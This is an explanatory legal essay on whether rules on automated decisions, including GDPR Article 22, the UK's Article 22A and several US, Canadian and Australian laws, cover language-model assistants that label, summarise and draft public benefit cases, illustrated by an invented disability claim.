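# Decision or recommendation: how rules on automated decisions treat language model assistants that summarise, draft and sort cases

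## How an assistant enters an official's decision

Public bodies make very large numbers of decisions about individual people, such as who receives a disability benefit, who may stay in a country and who may work with children. A decision is the act that fixes a person's legal position or access to something important. The official is the person with legal power to take it, whether a caseworker, an adjudicator or a judge. Many officials now use assistants, which are tools built on large language models that produce summaries, answers, drafts or labels for them. An assistant may produce a recommendation, which proposes an outcome for a particular case and leaves a person to adopt or reject it. It may also produce something that looks more modest, such as a two-page digest of a medical file.

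Whether the law on automated decisions covers any of this depends on its triggers, the words in a rule that determine whether its duties apply to a given use of a tool. For example, the United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the country's benefits, tells claimants when it may have taken an automated decision in their case and how they can ask for a person to review it, as the minister Andrew Western told Parliament in February 2026 (Western (2026), in *Social Security Benefits*).

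That practice applies only to "automated decisions". If a caseworker signed a letter after reading a machine's summary, the claimant would receive the notice only if the department counted that as an automated decision.

### How widely public bodies use these tools

At 11 US federal agencies, reported uses of generative AI rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a review by the audit office of Congress. The federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI of all kinds, up from 1,757 a year earlier, and agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The inventory includes uses that are not yet deployed, and FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that most were still in pre-deployment or pilot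 phases. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told the site that the growth probably came from new uses, better reporting and NASA, which alone listed 425.

Only 28 of the 367 AI uses that the US Department of Veterans Affairs listed for 2025 concern benefits processing, and most of those 28 had not yet gone into service, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026).

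In August and September 2026, Japan's Digital Agency surveyed 6,439 officials about Gennai, the government's own generative AI service. Among those who used it at least weekly, 71.7% were satisfied, and the agency estimated an average saving of about 1.83 hours a week per person (日本時事新聞, *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計*, 2026). The estimate comes from a questionnaire, so it probably reflects what officials believe they save. Experience with generative AI also varies widely. InnovateUS, which trains American public servants, gathered over 106,000 survey responses before its courses, and 51% of respondents had never used generative AI (Blake, *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports*, 2026). People who sign up for training may well have less experience than their colleagues.

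These counts don't show how many individual decisions pass through an assistant, but single deployments give a better idea. For example, *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the UK Home Office gave every caseworker deciding asylum claims a policy search tool in July 2025 and added interview summaries in April 2026.

### What a language model does

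A large language model is a program that produces likely text. Its developers split huge amounts of writing into short pieces, have the model predict missing pieces, and adjust its internal numbers until the predictions improve. Further training, often using people's ratings of its answers, makes the answers more useful. In an office, the software typically gives the model an instruction and some documents, and the model produces its output from both.

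*Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Pesch, 2025) examines the use of language models in administrative decisions. Nobody can trace with certainty which part of the input produced which part of the output. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely words, so the same file can yield a differently worded summary each time it is summarised. Models also sometimes fabricate information, and the invented sentences look much like the accurate ones.

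### One claim, from the envelope to the letter

In this invented example, Denise Rudd is 54 and packed parcels in a warehouse until she injured her back. She applies for a disability benefit, which requires a health condition that rules out regular full-time work for at least twelve months. She sends a form and a two-page handwritten letter, and the agency collects her medical records, which come to 1,140 pages.

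That length is realistic. According to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), the US Social Security Administration (SSA) receives about 2.2 million disability claims a year, one person's medical records can exceed 1,000 pages, and around 80% of the records are unstructured. As of August 2024, claimants waited 231 days for an initial determination. Long records and long waits give an agency reason to want help with reading.

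Ms Rudd's claim first goes through triage, the sorting of cases by priority, route or level of scrutiny before anyone decides them. The assistant receives a scan of her letter and produces the label "change of address", which sends the claim to the ordinary queue. The label is correct, because she has moved to her sister's flat. But the letter's last lines explain that her landlord evicted her, and a person who read them might have given the claim priority. Alan Firth, the caseworker who will decide the claim, sees the label and the claim's place in his queue. He can also open the letter, which is in the file.

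The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a system of this kind on about 25,000 scanned letters and documents a day. *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, DWP's public record from November 2025, describes two tools. The first looks for signs that a claimant is vulnerable, such as financial hardship or a risk of suicide, and staff receive a daily list to check. The second gives each remaining letter one of nine labels. The underlying model turns each candidate label into a statement and estimates whether the letter's text implies it. DWP says the system neither makes nor influences decisions on entitlement, and it entered "N/A" under the heading for appeals and review.

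Mr Firth opens the claim eleven weeks later. By then the assistant has received all 1,140 pages and produced a two-page summary with links to the source documents. The summary covers the diagnosis, the operation, the medication and the surgeon's last letter, which records that Ms Rudd has recovered well and can sit and walk unaided. It leaves out a physiotherapist's note on page 812, written five months after that letter, that she cannot sit for longer than twenty minutes. Every sentence in the summary is true. Mr Firth has access to the whole file, but he has no particular reason to open page 812.

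Agencies want summaries partly because the staff who read medical files are often not medical professionals. According to iTnews' *Veterans' Affairs tests using AI to tackle 82,645 unprocessed claims*, Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs built a prototype that extracts the body parts and dates at issue in a claim and writes a summary for staff, who may otherwise spend days or weeks on the documents. In Britain, the Disclosure and Barring Service, which keeps the lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults, uses such a tool on live cases. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the tool attaches a summary when a caseworker first opens a referral from the online portal, and that about 16 caseworkers handle some 1,200 cases a month. The service listed undue reliance on the summaries as a risk, and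 its remedies include training and a mandatory review of the source material.

After reading the summary, Mr Firth asks the assistant whether the rules allow a claimant who can do seated work to qualify. This time the assistant receives only his question and the agency's published guidance. It answers briefly that such a claimant normally does not qualify, and links to the passage. Two paragraphs further down, the guidance adds that seated work counts only if the claimant could keep it up through a normal working day. Mr Firth sees the answer and the link, and can click the link to read the rest of the guidance.

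About 300 claims staff at the Australian veterans' department have tested a chatbot for this purpose. A spokesperson stressed that it has no access to veterans' records and "does not make decisions or give recommendations", according to iTnews' *DVA trials ChatGPT-based tool with 300 staff*. Keeping personal data out of the tool protects privacy but does little to prevent incomplete answers on the law, and one such answer could affect every claim in which an official asks the same question.

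The assistant then drafts the decision letter from the claim form, its own summary and the agency's letter template. The draft contains a complete set of findings: Ms Rudd recovered well from surgery, can sit and walk unaided, remains capable of seated work and therefore does not qualify. It is the first output in the claim that meets the definition of a recommendation. Mr Firth sees a finished letter in his agency's usual style. The letter omits the physiotherapist's note because the assistant worked from the summary, which had already left it out.

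Pesch describes the same arrangement for a building permit: the model drafts a full decision with an explanation, and the official issues it unchanged, edits it or writes a different one. Another component, such as a program that applies fixed rules, can instead decide whether to grant the permit and leave the model to write the explanation. Agencies can also limit the tool to part of the text. Norway's Immigration Appeals Board lets up to 20 experienced case officers use Microsoft's Copilot Chat for selected tasks, such as the background section of a draft decision, according to EUAA's *UNE pilots 'The AI Lab' project to explore responsible AI*. The US veterans' department uses a tool to fill in parts of draft memos on toxic exposure, which take 30 to 60 minutes by hand. Its press secretary told Nextgov/FCW that the process "does not make any decisions about the claims".

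Mr Firth reads the draft, corrects a date and signs it; the assistant plays no part in the signing. Ms Rudd receives a refusal in his name, with a page of reasons and an explanation of her right to appeal. She does not receive the label, the summary or the answer about seated work, and nothing in the letter indicates that they exist.

### How an assistant differs from a risk score

Much of the older argument about machines in public decisions concerned the risk score, a number or category that predicts a person's future conduct or need from data about them. Predictive models are also used in benefits. The Social Security Administration has used them for years to pick out disability applications for faster review, as the National Academy of Social Insurance notes.

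Because scores share a fixed scale, an agency can count how many claimants scored above a threshold, compare the scores with what happened later, and check whether one group fares worse than another. An assistant produces free text, which can't be averaged, so somebody has to read a sample of its summaries against the files to learn whether they are any good. But an individual official can check a summary by following a link from a sentence to a page in the file, which a score alone doesn't allow.

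A score also serves one purpose, which the agency must choose before anyone builds the model, whereas the same assistant can translate a letter and draft a refusal with no change to the software. A description of the product therefore gives little information about the assistant's role in a given case. Even specialised tools can acquire new functions. SSA (2024) described IMAGEN, its tool for searching medical records, as a way to find relevant clinical content and also as "a foundation for machine-based decisional guidance".

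A summary can influence an official without giving advice. An official who receives a score of eight out of ten knows that it is a machine's assessment, but the summary of Ms Rudd's file contains none. Even so, "can sit and walk unaided" reads differently from "could sit and walk unaided at a check-up soon after surgery", and the omission of page 812 matters more than either wording. Human colleagues also make such choices when they summarise files, but an agency can ask them why a page seemed unimportant, whereas a model's explanation of its own omission is only more generated text.

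### Why rules attach to the decision

There is a respectable case for drawing the line at the decision. Ms Rudd's claim is pending until Mr Firth signs the refusal, which she can then appeal. The label and the summary did not change her legal position. A law that started with the decision would therefore seem to apply when the harm occurs, and it would give courts a dated event to examine.

A decision also has an identifiable author. German law generally requires written administrative acts to include a statement of grounds, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a similar duty to give reasons. According to Pesch, such duties mainly serve to inform the person concerned and to let courts and other bodies review what the authority did. Both purposes require someone who can answer for the reasons, as Mr Firth can, at least formally.

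Officials have always taken advice, and they can reject it. In the UK's Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, a health professional traditionally suggests how a claimant's difficulties fit the scoring criteria, and an official at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) decides whether the evidence supports that suggestion, according to GB News' *DWP overhaul declared 'recipe for disaster'*. If all advice carried the same duties as a decision, an agency would have to give notice and offer review for every internal memo and phone call, and officials might stop asking for advice they need.

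These reasons assume that the official knows, or could learn, the facts of the case independently of the advice. That assumption is weaker for Mr Firth. He is legally the author of the decision and can reject the draft, but he would judge it using facts from the assistant's summary and an understanding of the rule that came from the same assistant.

The American and Australian veterans' departments, DWP and the Disclosure and Barring Service run four different kinds of tool, and all have stressed that the tool does not decide, which closely fits the distinction between a decision and a recommendation. Ms Rudd's agency could truthfully say the same of everything its assistant produced. Some laws also cover outputs that influence a decision, and they define influence differently.

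If the duties start at the decision, they cover the signature on any reading. Whether they cover the draft is arguable, because it proposes an outcome that Mr Firth adopted almost word for word. The label, the summary and the answer about seated work propose no outcome, so a rule that covers only decisions and recommendations would miss all three.

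## Rules that apply only to solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made by machines alone. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that the article applies only if three conditions are all met: there is a decision, it is "based solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

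If all three hold, the law prohibits the decision in principle, whether or not the person objects. The law makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. People also have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The rule for health data is stricter and requires explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A disability claim consists largely of health data, so an agency that met the three conditions without realising it could easily be acting unlawfully.

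If any condition fails, Ms Rudd has none of these protections. Davis and Schwemer (2023) point out in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* that the rest of the GDPR still applies, so her agency needs a lawful basis for using her records and has to follow the law's general principles, including accuracy.

### How each condition can exclude an assistant

The GDPR covers only personal data. In Ms Rudd's claim, the assistant answered Mr Firth's question about seated work without using any data from her file, so Article 22 probably does not apply to that answer, even if it contributed to the refusal.

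The GDPR does not define "decision". Davis and Schwemer start from the legal scholar Lee Bygrave's remark that deciding about a person ordinarily means adopting an attitude, opinion or stance towards them, which differs from preparing or supporting a decision. The summary of Ms Rudd's file looks like preparation. The draft is harder to classify, because "does not qualify" is a stance, but Mr Firth had not yet adopted it.

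The word "solely" probably excludes more assistants from Article 22 than any other word in it. On the conventional reading, the article does not apply if a person has some discretion over the final outcome. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, it still applies if human oversight is "just a token gesture".

Refusing a benefit clearly has the required effect, but it is less clear whether the label on Ms Rudd's letter does. The label was an early step in what Binns and Veale call multi-stage profiling. It only sent her claim to the ordinary queue, although an eleven-week wait could be significant for someone whose landlord has evicted her.

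The conventional reading gives these results for her claim:

| Step | A decision? | Solely automated? | Legal or similar effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label "change of address" | Arguable | Yes | Perhaps, if the delay harms her |
| Summary of the file | Probably not | Yes | Not directly |
| Answer about seated work | Probably not | Yes | Not directly |
| Draft refusal | Arguable | Yes | Only once Mr Firth adopts it |
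| Signed refusal | Yes | Depends on Mr Firth's review | Yes |

The same act has to meet all three conditions. The assistant produced four of these outputs with no human involvement, but it is doubtful that any of them is a decision with the required effect. The refusal is clearly such a decision, but Mr Firth signed it. A machine can therefore work on a claim at almost every stage without making a solely automated decision.

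### SCHUFA: when a score is already the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is usually known as SCHUFA, after a German company that calculates how likely consumers are to repay a loan. SCHUFA assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The British and Australian departments have said much the same about their assistants.

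Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself a solely automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU read "decision", the first condition, broadly, partly because a decision may include "a measure" under recital 71, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the GDPR. A calculated probability of repayment could therefore be a decision. The second condition was met because nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which means automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone. On the third, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score therefore affected OQ significantly, so producing it was itself the decision.

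The court also found that treating the score as a mere preparatory act, and only the bank's refusal as a decision, would create a "lacuna in legal protection" and a risk that companies would use it to get around Article 22. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would have made no decision. The bank might have to explain its refusal, but banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. OQ would then have had a right to information that only SCHUFA could provide, and SCHUFA could have withheld it.

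On this reasoning, it matters little whether a bank clerk approves the refusal, because the solely automated decision has already happened.

The result depends heavily on how lenders behave, which the CJEU did not establish itself. As Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, noted, a score is not obviously a decision, and the court settled the point by relying on the lower court's description of lenders' behaviour. If banks had often lent to people with poor scores, the same calculation might not have counted as a decision. An agency therefore can't tell whether the judgment applies to it without knowing what its officials do with the software's output.

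### Whether the reasoning reaches a draft or a summary

Six months before the judgment, Davis and Schwemer had argued for a similar reading. Their example is LEGALESE, a tool that searches similar past cases to help a public servant decide, for instance, whether someone should receive a welfare benefit. They argued that "decision" should include recommendations and other measures that lead to a particular result for a person, since nothing in the wording limits it to the final decision. They also found it absurd that a human with an inconsequential role in the process could remove the protection.

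One objection is that "solely" seems to lose its function if recommendations to humans count as decisions. SCHUFA suggests that the word can still apply to the earlier step of producing the score, so a score that an analyst had reconsidered by hand might fall outside the article. The requirement that someone draws strongly on the output also excludes advice that people regularly reject.

Ms Rudd's draft refusal fits this reasoning fairly well, although it contains no score. It concerns one person, evaluates her health and capacity for work, and proposes an outcome. If the agency's records showed that officials sign nearly every refusal the assistant drafts, that would resemble the finding about banks. But officials who decide first and then ask for a matching letter would also sign nearly every draft, and the high rate would then reflect their own choice. Mr Firth gave the assistant no outcome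 to write up, so the draft came before his decision, though a court would need evidence of that order.

SCHUFA and the lender were also separate organisations, whereas Ms Rudd's agency both runs the assistant and takes the decision. It therefore can't refer her to somebody else for an explanation, and a court might see less of a gap in her legal protection. But the agency may be no better able to explain the decision than OQ's bank was, because it is hard to trace a language model's output back to its input.

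The summary is a much harder case. A bank can refuse everyone who scores below a threshold, but a summary contains no score that could lead to refusal. Mr Firth did draw strongly on it in the ordinary sense, because he learned most of what he knew about the claim from it. To show that it had what the CJEU called a "determining role", Ms Rudd would probably have to show that he would have decided differently if he had seen page 812. She would also have to persuade a court that selecting facts counts as evaluating her, even though every fact in the summary came from her own records. She could argue this because the omission made her look healthier than she was, but the court would have to extend SCHUFA a long way to agree.

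### Uber and Ola: proving that a person reviewed the case

Someone who can't show that the machine's output was already a decision can still argue that the human review was only symbolic. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes several cases, including one in Amsterdam in which drivers made this argument against the ride-hailing company Uber.

Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud, and the drivers challenged the decisions in court. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

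Six Uber drivers had separately asked for their data and for information on how the company's systems handled matching, pricing and ratings. There was a similar case against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated decision-making systems.

Uber had to prove the review was real, which matters because the person affected usually can't see how a reviewer worked. Ms Rudd's agency could easily prove that Mr Firth had the authority to grant her claim, but proving that he had enough information would be harder. He could have opened all 1,140 pages, but his only edit was a corrected date, and the agency may have no record that he looked beyond the summary.

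### The United Kingdom's Article 22A

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 22A to the UK's version of the GDPR. Under this article, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, updated its draft guidance on the new provisions on 31 March 2026.

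The legal consequences differ from those in the EU. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, organisations may take solely automated decisions with significant effects if they provide safeguards, but they may not rely on "recognised legitimate interest", a set of purposes that the law approves in advance. They may also use sensitive data, including health data, only on narrow grounds, such as when the person gives explicit consent, or when a law requires or authorises the decision and a condition of substantial public interest is also met. This second restriction would matter for a disability benefit.

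The ICO reads "decision" broadly, as a conclusion or outcome that follows some consideration or analysis and may influence actions or engage a person's rights. A decision must involve some evaluation of personal information. A lettings platform makes one if it refuses someone a lease after analysing their rental history and behaviour, but a payment system that rejects a type of card does not, because it only applies a rule that a human set. Read literally, the definition could cover Ms Rudd's draft refusal and perhaps even the statement that she can sit and walk unaided. But the decision must also be significant, and the ICO's examples of legal effects are outcomes such as refusing a benefit or issuing a fine.

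For human involvement to be meaningful, the ICO expects a person to:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have suitable training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The person must review each decision before it takes effect, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The organisation should keep a record of how the person was involved. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement.

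The list is not exhaustive, but it oddly omits the time a reviewer has for each case. A well-trained caseworker with full authority seems to meet most of the criteria even with only ten minutes to review a 1,140-page file.

The last criterion also works less well for assistants than for scores. The assistant wrote Ms Rudd's draft mainly from its own summary. If Mr Firth carefully compared the draft with the summary, he would arguably have taken into account the data behind the draft, but he still wouldn't know about page 812. A reviewer can check a machine's inference by looking at the same material, but this helps little when the machine also selected the material.

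### What employers called decision support

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its work on automated recruitment, compares employers' accounts of their tools with how they used them. Most of the employers thought the tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

Typically, software scored each candidate, and a hiring manager viewed the scores on a dashboard and selected people by hand. Employers argued that this was meaningful involvement, but they could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications, and managers often seemed unlikely to look at low scorers at all. In the ICO's case study, the tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the greens and glances at the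 reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person made each one. If a recruiter instead weighs every candidate's score, answers and CV, the involvement is meaningful.

The ICO describes patterns it saw "frequently" but gives no rates, so its findings are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

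The same manager using the same software can therefore produce a human decision about one candidate and a solely automated decision about the next. In a benefits office, the rules that apply to each claim would depend on how carefully the caseworker considered it. A department that classified each tool only once, when it bought it, could not know which claimants should receive a notice like DWP's.

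### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that would change Article 22. The European data protection authorities, EDPB and EDPS (2026), asked for clarification of the new wording. They also wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

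The member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, moved in the same direction. Their first draft appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure, according to the digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a second draft that keeps the prohibition and clarifies that, under the exception for contracts, an automated decision could be necessary even if a human could also have taken it. A further draft from May by the Council of the EU (2026) takes the same approach.

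The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only once the Parliament also has a position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Rudl expects that in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until the institutions agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

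The amendment would probably change little for assistants in public offices, because the May draft keeps the words "decision" and "solely", and agencies don't usually grant benefits under a contract. Uber's drivers could lose more. Turki reports that Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the Commission's amendments to past cases in a study for the European Trade Union Institute. They argue that Uber could defend automated fraud detection as necessary for its contracts with drivers.

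The same study warns that the Commission's proposed limits on requests for access to personal data could let an employer refuse a worker who wanted the data as evidence in a dispute. The Council's May draft focuses instead on requests where the organisation can show abusive intent. Limits on access could also matter to benefit claimants. Ms Rudd's letter does not mention the summary, and asking for her data is one of the few ways she could find out about it.

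### The case for a narrow trigger

There are good reasons not to extend Article 22 to everything an official reads. In the EU, it prohibits decisions that meet its conditions, which is a severe response to a search tool or a translation. If every summary counted as a decision, an agency would need a specific law or the claimant's explicit consent before it could summarise a medical file, and consent means little from someone who needs the money. Narrow conditions also give organisations a reason to keep people involved. The ICO tells employers they can either make human involvement meaningful for every candidate or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards.

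The argument that such rules give certainty is weaker. A rule that applied only when no person had signed the decision would be very certain but very easy to evade. Courts and regulators have made evasion harder by looking at what the person did, which has made the rule much less certain. After SCHUFA, an organisation has to know how strongly people rely on an output. Under the ICO's approach, it also has to know whether they properly considered each case. Experiments on how well people review machine advice give some reason to check this rather than assume it.

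Cost is a better argument, but it mostly concerns how heavy the duties should be. For example, a law could allow an agency to use a machine to summarise Ms Rudd's file but require the agency to tell her it had done so.

The most serious criticism is that the test depends on the official's conduct, while the fault may lie in the material the official received. Suppose that Mr Firth has excellent training and plenty of time. He reads the summary twice, questions the draft, rewrites two paragraphs and refuses the claim for reasons he could defend. His involvement is meaningful by the standards of both the Amsterdam court and the ICO, so the refusal is not solely automated, even though he has not read the physiotherapist's note on page 812.

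## Rules that apply when an output influences a decision

Some laws on automated decisions apply even if a person properly reviewed the case. Whether they apply depends on how much a tool's output contributed to the decision, and each law words this requirement differently. Six of these wordings follow, roughly from narrowest to widest.

### Six wordings

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover technology that businesses use to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making, a phrase that CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, wanted Colorado to treat as a model. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that "substantially replace" means using the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person is involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant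 information, and have the authority to change the decision. This test is close to Europe's tests for solely automated decisions. The regulations apply only to businesses and do not cover public benefits.

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025. It treats a use of AI as "high-impact" if the output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The agency must test the tool before using it, assess its impact and monitor it, among other duties. A decision can have more than one principal basis, and the output may be one of them even when an official signs the decision. Even if the US veterans' department is right that its memo-drafting tool makes no decisions, it would still have to ask whether the memos are a principal basis for the department's decisions.

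New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring and promotion. The city department that enforces the law has defined this phrase more narrowly than the word "assist" suggests. A tool is covered only if its output is the sole factor, counts for more than any other single factor, or is used to overrule a conclusion that the employer reached by other means. The law therefore doesn't apply to an employer who gives equal weight to a machine's score and an interviewer's score.

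Colorado's requirements apply when an output can "materially influence" a decision. In an example from the state's August 2026 draft rules, almost the same employer gives equal weight to a machine's score and the interviewers' scores, and has to explain the tool's role to a rejected candidate (Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026)).

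Australia's new privacy duty starts on 10 December 2026. It applies if a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one, even if the program doesn't propose anything. The organisation only has to describe such uses in its general privacy policy. A claimant like Ms Rudd would learn that the agency uses programs in decisions of this kind, but she would not receive a notice about her own claim.

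Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, covers technology that "assists or replaces" the judgment of human decision-makers. The directive does not limit "assists" with a qualifier such as "substantially" or "principal". Departments must complete an impact assessment, and the stricter duties depend on its result.

Colorado has argued about its wording at more length than anyone else, and it has already repealed one version.

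### Why Colorado replaced its first law

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's first AI Act on 17 May 2024, and legislators later postponed its start to 30 June 2026, according to GLACIS, a compliance company. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, calls it the first comprehensive state AI law in the country. The Act imposed a duty of reasonable care on the developers of "high-risk" systems and on deployers, the organisations that use them. A system was high-risk if it made an important decision about a person or was a "substantial factor" in one. An output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome, whether or not it did.

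Most of the opposition concerned cost. According to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado, and the replacement took several years to negotiate. The AI company xAI sued over the Act in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The attorney general, Phil Weiser, then confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, and an executive order from President Trump challenging state AI laws added to the uncertainty (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*).

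On 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the Act was due to take effect, Polis signed a bill that repealed and replaced it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)). The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the compulsory risk-management programmes and the impact assessments (the law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*). Most of the remaining duties involve telling people about a tool and letting them ask for a review.

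The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, but xAI's case is still pending. Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, that a court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

### How Colorado defines material influence

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* sets two requirements for an output to count as a material influence. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning more than a negligible one. It must also affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying", or by otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. The EU AI Act also refers to material influence, but as a limit on an exemption.

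The second part looks stricter than the 2024 wording because an output must now affect the outcome, not merely be capable of affecting it. But the closing words, about how someone makes the decision, are loose. A two-page summary that replaces 1,140 pages changes how Mr Firth decides, so if the definition stood alone, Ms Rudd would have a fair argument that the Act covered the summary.

The Act excludes any tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. That list includes nearly everything the assistant did in her claim, where it routed her letter with a label, summarised her file and drafted the refusal. Like the GDPR, the Act applies only to the processing of personal data, so it doesn't cover the answer about seated work either.

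A second exclusion overlaps with the first but has a condition. Using a tool to summarise, organise or present information doesn't count as a consequential decision (the Act's term for a decision in one of the areas it covers), provided that the system produces no score, recommendation, classification or "other inference" that materially influences the result. The first exclusion depends on what the person uses the tool for and the second on what the tool produces, so the same summary can qualify for one and not the other. If the assistant had written "capable of seated work" in an ordinary digest, Mr Firth would still have been using it to summarise, but it would have produced an inference about Ms Rudd.

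In August the attorney general's office proposed to define "other inference" as any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion reached by the ADMT", the Act's abbreviation for automated decision-making technology (Colorado Department of Law, *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2026). The statement that Ms Rudd has recovered well is an opinion, but her surgeon reached it and the assistant only repeated it. The assistant's choice to include that opinion and leave out the physiotherapist's note does not fit the definition easily, because the summary never states that choice. The notice also states outright that the output of tools used solely to summarise or draft would fall outside "materially influence". *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, called this a "helpful carve-out" for employers.

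The word "solely" could still bring some drafts within the rules. Ms Rudd could argue that the assistant was recommending a refusal as well as drafting it, because the draft came before Mr Firth's decision.

It is also unclear whether the Act binds her agency. The Act covers decisions on public benefits, "including eligibility and renewal determinations", but a deployer is "a person doing business in Colorado", and the text does not settle whether a state benefits office does business. The August draft rules use a cut in someone's energy subsidy as an example, which suggests that the drafters had some public benefits in mind, although private bodies can also run such schemes.

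### Who has to prove the influence

A claimant can rarely show what an official was thinking, so the Act allows the attorney general to write presumptions. The August notice offered two possible standards. Both would have presumed material influence if a recommendation, score or similar output concerned the person, was consistent with the outcome, and was either reviewed by the decision-maker or used to screen what the decision-maker saw.

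The standards differed in how a deployer could overcome the presumption. Under the first, a factor was negligible if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and the best evidence was a judgment that the official had recorded before seeing the output. Under the second, a factor was negligible if it wasn't substantial, for example because other information played a significantly larger role. The deployer could show that the official had independently reviewed substantial information, that the outcome was consistent with it, and that the official had the authority and knowledge to decide.

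Suppose the assistant had recommended refusing Ms Rudd's claim, and Mr Firth had seen the recommendation before spending an hour reading her medical records. The first standard would probably still have covered the recommendation, because he saw it before forming a view, but the second probably would not have.

The office chose the second standard in an interim draft on 6 October, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce. The draft brings back "substantial factor", the phrase legislators had removed from the Act five months earlier.

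Crenshaw supported it but attacked the presumption, arguing that it "conflates correlation with causation". A trained reviewer who independently reached the tool's conclusion would trigger the presumption just by being right, and he thought this would also weaken the incentive to have people review cases at all. He is right that agreement proves little, since an official and a machine will agree on most easy claims whether or not either influenced the other. But the presumption only determines who has to bring evidence. It seems fair to ask this of the deployer, which can record what its staff read and when, while Ms Rudd doesn't even know there was a summary.

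Consumer groups pushed the other way, and EPIC, a privacy organisation, testified for stronger rules at the public hearing on 26 October.

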